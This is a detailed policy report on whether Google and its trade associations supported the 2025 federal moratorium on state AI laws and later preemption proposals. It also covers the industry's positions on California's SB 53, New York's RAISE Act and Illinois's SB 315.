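Google wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but it does not appear to have publicly endorsed the 2025 moratorium. The proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, including any frontier law that California or New York passed. INCOMPAS lobbied for it, reportedly on behalf of members that included Google, and Google would not comment. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California Assembly.

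### What the House passed

The moratorium was one subsection of H.R. 1, a tax and spending bill of more than a thousand pages that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the moratorium's text, which would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems were defined as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, which could have included a simple formula for ranking job applicants.

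States could still have enforced provisions that carried a criminal penalty. They could also have enforced a law that met three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up its adoption, for example through easier licensing;
- it put no substantive requirements on AI, such as design, documentation or liability rules, unless federal law imposed them or a general law applied them equally to comparable systems without AI;
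- any fee it charged was reasonable and based on cost.

Because these conditions were joined with "and", a literal reading would have exempted a general consumer protection law only if its main purpose was to promote AI. That would have made the exception for general laws almost useless. A court might have avoided that result by deciding that a general law did not "regulate" AI in the first place.

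The moratorium would probably have blocked a state frontier AI law under either reading. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about their models, on pain of civil penalties, so it would have fit none of the exceptions. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

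The House text did not replace the state rules with federal ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had warned against this in February. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes him telling a technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

### How the Senate changed it

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills, and a ban on enforcing state laws looked like an obvious violation.

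Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. His 5 June version required states to accept it to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The text now called the moratorium a "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the revised provision on 22 June, according to Mintz (2025).

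Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million of new funding. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a court would most likely apply it to all $42.45 billion of BEAD money. The parliamentarian reopened the question, and Obsolete reported that the next draft put a state's share of the older money at risk only if the state took some of the new funding.

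Arnold and Bullock also thought that companies could probably enforce the condition themselves. If a state had accepted the money and then sued a developer under a state AI law, the developer could have raised the moratorium as a defense.

But under the Senate version, a state could refuse the BEAD money and keep its laws. Obsolete calculated that Montana and New York were due similar amounts, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. The states most likely to pass frontier laws therefore had the least reason to accept the money. This made the Senate version much less useful to Google than the House version, at least against California and New York.

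The last version was a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians.

| Version | Length | States affected | Laws that states could still enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All | Laws that help AI adoption, criminal provisions and, in theory, some general laws |
| Senate, late June | 10 years | Those that took new BEAD money | "Tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection |
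| Cruz and Blackburn, 29 June | 5 years | Those that took new BEAD money | General laws and laws on child safety or a person's voice and likeness, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

The condition about burdens could have cancelled the new exceptions. Critics quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* pointed out that a law written to address a problem with AI burdens AI by design. The compromise would not have protected frontier laws anyway, since they concern neither children nor musicians.

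Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so. She said states had to stay free to protect their citizens until Congress passed its own laws on child safety and online privacy, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Her amendment to strike the moratorium passed at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, and the log in Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted against it.

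The vote margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the moratorium failed because of how its sponsors wrote it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator opposed the idea. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, her colleagues presumably saw no point in voting for a proposal that was going to lose.

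### How good is the evidence about Google?

There is good evidence that Google supported preemption in general. In its March 2025 comments to the White House, it asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar case in an interview, asking how companies could cope with varied state rules and still compete with China (IBTimes UK, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress to Pass a National AI*).

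Neither statement is an endorsement of H.R. 1. Google wrote its comments about two months before the House text appeared, and it asked for a "unified national framework" for frontier models, which the House text did not contain. Someone can want a national law to replace state laws but oppose suspending them without a replacement. For example, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that sponsors state AI safety bills, told Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, that he would welcome a strong federal safety law with preemption but opposed the moratorium because it removed any pressure on companies to negotiate. Anthropic also objected to the lack of a federal plan.

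The evidence connecting Google to the moratorium itself comes mainly from a June 2025 Financial Times report, which other outlets summarized in different ways. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* cites unnamed sources who said technology companies' lobbyists were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban, and adds that INCOMPAS chief executive Chip Pickering had lobbied on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. AppleInsider attributes the lobbying to INCOMPAS alone. Obsolete mentions one lobbyist working for all four companies.

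These accounts agree that someone was lobbying for the moratorium on behalf of a group that included Google. They don't establish whether Google had hired a lobbyist or INCOMPAS was speaking for its members. If it was INCOMPAS, the lobbying would be weaker evidence that Google supported the moratorium, especially as Google's own 2025 list of memberships doesn't include INCOMPAS.

Lobbying records are unlikely to settle whether Google supported the moratorium, because companies do not have to state their positions in them. It is unconfirmed whether Alphabet's report for the second quarter of 2025 named the AI provision. An entry for H.R. 1 alone would show very little, since a company of Alphabet's size had obvious reasons to lobby on a huge tax bill.

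Reporters asked Google about the moratorium without getting an answer. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025), published on 11 June, lists Google among the companies that had stayed largely quiet and did not respond. Google did not reply to Obsolete either, and the Financial Times got no comment from any of the four companies. Bellan and Zeff asked Google whether any existing state law had hindered it and had received no answer by 27 June.

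Google's silence could reflect support, opposition or a wish to stay out of a fight among Republicans. But Google could easily have distanced itself from the moratorium, as Anthropic did, and it chose not to. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger companies avoided asking for blanket deregulation because it might look greedy, though "they all wanted it", in Obsolete's paraphrase. The same lobbyist said the proposal had originated with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

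Google would therefore probably have welcomed the moratorium, and its own lobbyists may have worked for it. Newspapers that listed Google among the supporters of preemption were right, but supporting preemption does not establish that Google asked for a ten-year ban with no federal standard.

### What the associations asked for

INCOMPAS gave the moratorium the clearest public support of the associations discussed here. Pickering called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" and said it was equally important in the race against China. The US Chamber of Commerce, which Google also pays, said it supported the moratorium because it would stop "confusing" state and local rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), companies had largely left the lobbying to groups like these.

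TechNet had made a narrower request in March, before the House text existed. In comments quoted by Obsolete, it suggested that the federal government block state laws on developing frontier models until there were national standards. This would not have affected state laws on deepfakes, hiring software and most other uses of AI.

For a frontier bill, however, TechNet's version was no less restrictive than the House's, since both would have blocked SB 53. TechNet's could also have lasted longer, because it had no fixed end date and states would have had to wait until Congress adopted standards. But it did make the pause depend on a federal replacement, which the House text did not.

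What NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress told Congress about the moratorium is unconfirmed. Chamber of Progress was still criticizing state regulation in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quotes Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state government relations, as saying lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state". His remark is about what states should do, so it doesn't show the group's position on the federal text.

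The idea of a moratorium seems to have come from outside the trade associations. Obsolete traced it to a May 2024 blog post in which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank partly funded by Google, proposed a "learning period" without state regulation. R Street also co-signed NetChoice's request to veto SB 1047. None of this shows that Google commissioned the idea, since a think tank may accept a company's money for work it would have done anyway.

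### Do state AI laws conflict?

The patchwork argument is strongest when a company cannot obey one state's law without breaking another's. Supporters of the moratorium had trouble finding examples. When Obsolete asked for some, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. A company's lawyers would have to work out which products each law covers, but the company could still obey all of the laws.

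Colorado's requirement that employers keep hiring data to show they did not discriminate does not conflict with California's right to have personal data deleted. California's law lets a company keep data that another law requires it to hold.

At a panel in December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better example: laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company might well struggle to prove it had checked someone's age after deleting the evidence. But this is a problem in online safety law, and Congress could fix it without affecting any frontier AI law.

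Many other state laws repeat one another. Bellan and Zeff noted that eight states, including Alabama, California and Texas, had passed laws against deceptive AI-generated election media, and suggested that such overlap could make the patchwork easier to navigate. This is probably right for the basic design of a product, although the laws can still differ in their exceptions and penalties.

In June 2025 there was hardly a patchwork of state laws on frontier models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 was unfinished, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so a moratorium on frontier laws would have been preventive. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that prevention was the original plan, and that companies facing bills in several states hoped to make other legislators wonder whether their own bills would survive. Preventing a patchwork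 is a sensible aim, but it requires evidence about what states are likely to do, and the number of bills introduced is a poor guide. Field reported that by early June states had introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025 and had adopted or enacted just over 75.

### What would a patchwork cost?

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94%, was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI.

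CCIA's figure depends on its own assumptions about how much state laws slow AI adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and it does not estimate compliance costs. It also covers state AI laws in general. Most of the productivity gain would presumably come from ordinary businesses using AI, and requiring a handful of developers to publish safety frameworks could slow that use only indirectly. The figure therefore provides little support for preempting frontier laws.

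Jutta Williams, who has worked on regulatory compliance and responsible AI at Google, Meta and elsewhere, told Field that fragmented rules create costs, internal friction and confusion. Emily Peterson-Cassin of the activist group Demand Progress said in Bellan and Zeff's article that companies comply with different state regulations all the time, and that the most powerful companies in the world can certainly manage it. Both claims are plausible. Williams was talking about many kinds of companies, and Peterson-Cassin's argument is strongest for the ones that frontier bills cover.

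Schruers has argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from a state. This could be true of a state law on chatbots or hiring software. But it is a weak argument against SB 53, because that bill's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Obsolete observed that companies usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them. If so, complying with a patchwork of state laws costs a developer roughly as much as complying with the strictest one, plus some paperwork. The more serious complaint, which some conservatives raised, is that California's legislature would then end up writing rules for the whole country. This objection is fair, since people in Montana do not vote for California's legislators. But the remedy is a federal law, and the moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules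 to replace them.

### What the opponents replied

Forty state attorneys general called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", in a letter excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. They also complained that Congress was offering no rules of its own to replace the states' rules. Seventeen Republican governors, 260 state legislators and the conservative Heritage Foundation also objected, so the dispute was not partisan.

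Most of these opponents were defending laws about uses of AI. The attorneys general were worried about sexually explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. If Cruz had proposed TechNet's narrower moratorium, he would have avoided many of their objections, but not the one about the lack of federal rules.

Some of the criticism was exaggerated. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper against an earlier House draft, claimed that a self-driving car could break the speed limit in a school zone with complete immunity. A court would have tried hard to avoid that outcome, and the bill's exception for general laws was plainly meant to prevent it. But the paper was right that the exception was badly drafted, and Cruz's later wording about "tech-neutral" laws suggests that he saw the problem.

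California State Senator Scott Wiener answered the demand for national rules by pointing to data privacy. California passed its privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and he noted in 2024 that Congress had still not passed a national one. Anyone who asks a state to wait for Congress needs to explain why AI would be different. After the vote, supporters of preemption began to say more about what the federal rules would contain.

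### The defense bill and the executive order

Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that Google, OpenAI and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules. The article names Google itself rather than a trade association, so it is better evidence of direct advocacy than most of what appeared in June.

Cruz published a legislative framework in September and promised to bring the moratorium back. In November, President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called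 this the technology giants' second such defeat of the year and named Google among the companies that had argued for a preemptive federal standard. This is evidence that Google wanted federal preemption, but not that it supported a particular text.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD money, which revived part of Cruz's plan. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order could still discourage state legislators who wanted to avoid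 a federal lawsuit.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation preempted laws like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflicted with it. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on the federal government's suit against the original.

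### From the White House framework to Google's own plan

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal rulemaking agency, and the technology industry praised the framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Schruers said the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership" and warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges.

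Google published a more detailed plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), in June. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency. The organization would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes binding rules for stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies that had developed a frontier model would become members. The initial threshold for a frontier model would be 10^26 operations, until someone devised a test based on capability.

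Each member would publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, it would attest to the organization that it had done both. Independent auditors would check every year whether the member had followed its framework, and later whether it met technical standards, but their reports would stay confidential. These duties are close to SB 53's, but they restore the audits dropped from that bill. The House moratorium would have imposed no duties on developers.

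The paper doesn't explicitly call for preemption. It says the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, and that leading labs need a unified framework. Google could have meant that federal law should displace state frontier laws, or only that states should follow a federal standard once it existed. The first reading is more likely given Google's comments in March 2025, but the paper's wording would also allow Google to accept less than full preemption.

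Google also wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring frontier frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but it did not name the bills. The description fits SB 53. However, Google apparently took no public position on that bill in 2025, so the statement does not show that Google supported it without confirmation from other records.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, promoted the plan in July on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). By then, Google was speaking about federal frontier rules in its own name, which it had largely avoided during the fight over the moratorium.

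### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte also changed his approach. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that paired preemption with federal rules. It would have barred states from passing laws that target the development of AI models, such as requirements to test models before release, but would have let them regulate how people use AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that technology firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it. The draft was much closer to TechNet's March 2025 request than to the House moratorium, and it would have affected state frontier laws most.

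Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating a rival package with the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it combined preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and protections against digital imitations of performers. She had said she abandoned the 2025 compromise because there were no such federal protections.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of a modern frontier bill. Because the ban applies to "new" obligations, it might spare a law already in force, like SB 53, but it would prevent California from strengthening that law.

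*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the summary is accurate, the bill would no longer guarantee the single national rule that the industry has wanted since 2025, because any state could still set stronger protections.

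It is unconfirmed whether Google, NetChoice, TechNet or Chamber of Progress has taken a position on the FRONTIER Act. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising it in July, but that is weak evidence that CCIA opposes it. Google's plan covers all three areas in which the bill would have restricted the states, so the company may find the federal duties easier to accept than the floor.

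Schruers said at the December panel that the question was whether the country would have a harmonized national approach, and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. A federal floor would produce such an approach only if states chose not to exceed it. Butler, on the same panel, thought Congress could make that more likely by matching the strongest protections states had already adopted, and could leave the courts to resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was unwilling to give up state authority even briefly, and criticized a proposal for three years of preemption in a federal frontier law, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

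## What did they say about New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 bills?

Google does not appear to have taken a public position on New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, although Alphabet paid for lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. CCIA and NetChoice asked for vetoes of both. Their objections narrowed considerably after SB 53 became law. In New York they had opposed the principle of holding developers responsible for misuse of their models, but when they requested a veto in Illinois, they objected only to a clause requiring annual independent audits. It is unconfirmed what Google or the associations said about California's SB 813 and AB 1405.

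### New York's bill in June 2025

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that it applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. They had to write safety plans and report incidents that raised the risk of harm, and they could not deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But the National Law Review noted that the sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

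Before the vote, eight organizations, including CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and SIIA, signed a joint letter to legislative leaders, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Google's 2025 list includes all of them except the Business Software Alliance. The signatories objected to annual independent audits, to holding developers responsible for misuse by third parties, and to New York regulating companies in other states. They also asked why, if models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed university project. That was a fair question, but legislators could have fixed the inconsistency by covering Empire AI too.

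The audit requirement was probably removed before the bill passed. Neither CCIA nor NetChoice complained about audits when they wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in June, and Lapowsky did not list audits among the provisions that Hochul later tried to remove. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) instead dates the removal to after the bill's passage, following months of negotiation. If the earlier date is right, the associations had already got their most concrete demand, although the letter alone does not show that they caused the change.

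On 17 June, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. In the request, *New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for what criminals did, rely on vague standards, stifle innovation and compel speech. He named no amendments that would satisfy NetChoice and asked Hochul to encourage a federal approach instead.

Hedger's argument about blame is inconsistent. He complained that developers would have to answer for "unforeseen, creative misuses", but he then quoted the bill's own limit of "reasonably foreseeable" misuse. He argued more convincingly that "reasonable" and "appropriately" leave a developer unsure what a court would expect. His free speech argument relied on a 2024 federal appeals court ruling in one of NetChoice's California cases. That court's decisions do not bind courts in New York. The same argument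 would also apply to SB 53's disclosure rules.

CCIA (2025) called for a veto on the same day, mainly because of liability. It said the bill would punish developers for uses they could not control and remove legal protections they relied on, which would especially harm openly shared models. The problem with open models is real, as it was under SB 1047. But CCIA did not mention that the bill was about critical harm, so someone who read only its press release might think developers would be liable for any misuse.

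Tech:NYC, the New York technology association that Google pays, said a day later that the bill "misses the mark" and would burden startups and industries such as finance and medicine (Tech:NYC (2025)). The National Law Review described the group as representing Google and Meta and said it had strongly urged a veto. The group's worry about startups is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, because few startups spend that much on training. A bank that only used someone else's model would not have reached the threshold either.

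Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* also names Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. TechNet's position on the bill is unconfirmed.

Few details are known about Google's own role. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta had focused their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. That report is stronger evidence of direct advocacy than anything on record for SB 53, but it does not show whether Alphabet wanted a veto, amendments or California's wording.

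### How SB 53 became New York's text

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can use that time to negotiate a "chapter amendment", a second bill that changes the first after it becomes law. Hochul used this power to propose replacing the whole RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her replacement text was nearly identical to SB 53.

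Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, asked for something similar in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). She said that Hochul and the sponsors could create a national standard by bringing New York's rules into line with the framework already "more or less agreed to" in California. This is the clearest case of a Google-funded association asking another state to follow SB 53. Three months earlier, CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber were still asking Wiener to change that framework.

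Hochul may have gone further than Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said the group had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources disliked the draft, so they had a reason to make Hochul look more extreme than the industry. But their account is compatible with what Samuels said, because Tech:NYC could want the two states' laws to match and still prefer some of the RAISE Act's clauses.

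The sponsors wanted a stronger law than California's and at first refused to copy it exactly. They reached a deal with Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The sponsors introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
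| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not deploy them | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incidents covered | Include those that only raise the risk of harm | Mostly those that have already caused harm |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or suffers injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
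| Start date | Early 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators did win some concessions from Hochul, who had proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and a $1 million cap on all fines. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), developers must also describe their safety measures in "detail" and explain how they will "handle" risks, while Hochul's draft had required them to explain only how they would "approach" them. A new state office will oversee AI, with broader authority than its California counterpart. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

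The 72-hour deadline was only a partial victory for legislators, because they got faster reports about fewer events. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that the deadline now applies to a "critical safety incident", a term that mostly covers events in which harm has already happened. A developer has to warn the state in advance only if it recognizes a catastrophic risk, which requires predicting how much harm an event could do. Gounardes's office said he had made every theft of model weights reportable to close a loophole in California's law, and the amendment created the same loophole in New York's.

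The amendment addressed several of the associations' complaints. It removed the ban on risky releases, so developers no longer have to guess what a court would call an unreasonable risk before they launch a model, which was Hedger's most persuasive objection. Copying California also reduced the patchwork of differing state rules. But NetChoice did not get the federal rules it had wanted in place of New York's. The amendment also did not resolve the compelled speech complaint, because developers still have to publish statements about risk.

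The revenue threshold made no difference to Google, which is far above it, but it helped competitors that had raised a lot of investment and had little revenue. Google benefited from the lower penalties and the removal of the release ban.

Google's associations should not get most of the credit for the changes. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. The American Innovators Network, a startup group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements before Hochul's deadline, and a super PAC funded partly by the same firm attacked Bores. The newspaper also cited a New York Times report that Samuels had helped Hochul raise campaign money in San Francisco. Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul, whose spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions.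 Letters seem to have had little effect, since 73 of the 79 that legislators received supported the original bill.

When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) called the act's alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Six months earlier, the group had warned that the bill would squander New York's lead in AI.

### Illinois and the audit clause

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the model of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents and register with the state. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois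 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has stronger whistleblower rules and stops local governments from regulating AI.

The legislature moved quickly. The bill became public on 13 May, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and passed the House on 27 May. Google-funded associations objected at each stage:

- **20 May:** TechNet's representative told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.
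- **22 May:** The Consumer Technology Association (2026) asked the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, to wait until California and New York had put their laws into practice. It also wanted a safe harbor and clearer rules on liability when customers modify a model.
- **26 May:** Amy Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, NetChoice's testimony to the House, asked members to reject the bill, or at least to remove the audits or study them first.
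- **2 June:** In a veto request under the same title, Bos (2026) gave Pritzker another option, an amendatory veto. This would have sent the bill back to the legislature with a recommendation to strike the audit clause.
- **5 June:** In CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the only objection was to the audits. CCIA wanted Illinois to study their feasibility first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do.

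Chamber of Progress opposed the bill as well, according to the NYU Stern Center.

The associations did not all write their objections independently. Bos and CCIA both wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" existed for the audits, and in the next sentence each listed the same three missing things in the same order: certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms. One association may have copied the other, or both may have worked from a shared draft.

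In May, Bos argued that the bill's key terms were too vague, asking whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, and said the bill banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk. She mentioned neither point in June. Davis Wright Tremaine does not mention a ban among the law's notable differences from California's and New York's, so legislators may have removed it, or Bos may have misread the bill.

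**Are the audits impossible?** The associations were right that AI safety auditing is a young profession without agreed standards. The audits once proposed for SB 53 would not have started until 2030 for this reason, and Illinois allowed much less time. But the NYU Stern Center describes the audits as a check on whether companies follow their own standards. If Larkspur AI, the invented developer, has promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor can check that it ran the tests and doesn't have to decide how much danger is acceptable. This is harder if a company has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, although the company could fix that by writing a clearer promise.

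CCIA reasonably asked who would license auditors and what standards they would apply, and a study could have helped answer those questions. But a state can also answer them while a mandate is pending, and the mandate gives firms a reason to enter the market. Bos nearly conceded this when she wrote that qualified auditors "could eventually emerge". Google's own plan for federal rules, published the same month as the two veto requests, also included annual independent audits. The industry-funded organization it proposed would supply some of the structure the associations said Illinois lacked.

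Bos's warning about startups was weaker, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. CTA's concern about haste was reasonable, because two weeks is a short time to consider a first-of-its-kind requirement.

The associations got little of what they asked for. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments in May clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include, protected proprietary information, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. These changes addressed some of the industry's practical worries, but the article attributes them to the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. TechNet was still unhappy after the amendments, and Pritzker signed the bill with the audits in it.

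The press reported no statement from Google on Illinois's SB 315. NBC News, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply to questions about the bill. Organizations in Illinois can register a position with a legislative committee by filing a short form called a witness slip. It is unconfirmed whether Google filed one, or whether the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which Google pays, took a position.

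### Did SB 53 soften the opposition?

It narrowed the arguments more than it changed the requests, except at Tech:NYC.

| Organization | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No known public position; Alphabet lobbied on bills like it | No known public position |
| CCIA | Veto | Veto, because of the audits |
| NetChoice | Veto | Veto, or remove the audits |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
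| TechNet | Unconfirmed | Concerned about the audits |
| SIIA | Opposed before passage | Unconfirmed |
| CTA | Unconfirmed | Wait for results from other states |
| Tech:NYC | Opposed, then asked for alignment with California | Unconfirmed |

NetChoice changed its argument. In 2025 it told Hochul that differing state AI laws would create an "untenable compliance nightmare". A year later Bos complained that SB 315 went "materially further" than California's and New York's laws, and offered to let the rest of the bill stand if the audits were removed. NetChoice still disliked those laws, but its members already had to obey California's and would soon have to obey New York's. A third version of the same duties would therefore add fairly little work, and the audits were the main new burden.

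CCIA and CTA made a similar adjustment. CCIA said it supported "thoughtful and workable" AI governance and did not object to the parts of the bill that resembled SB 53, but it still asked Pritzker to reject the whole bill. CTA thanked Illinois for trying to align with other states.

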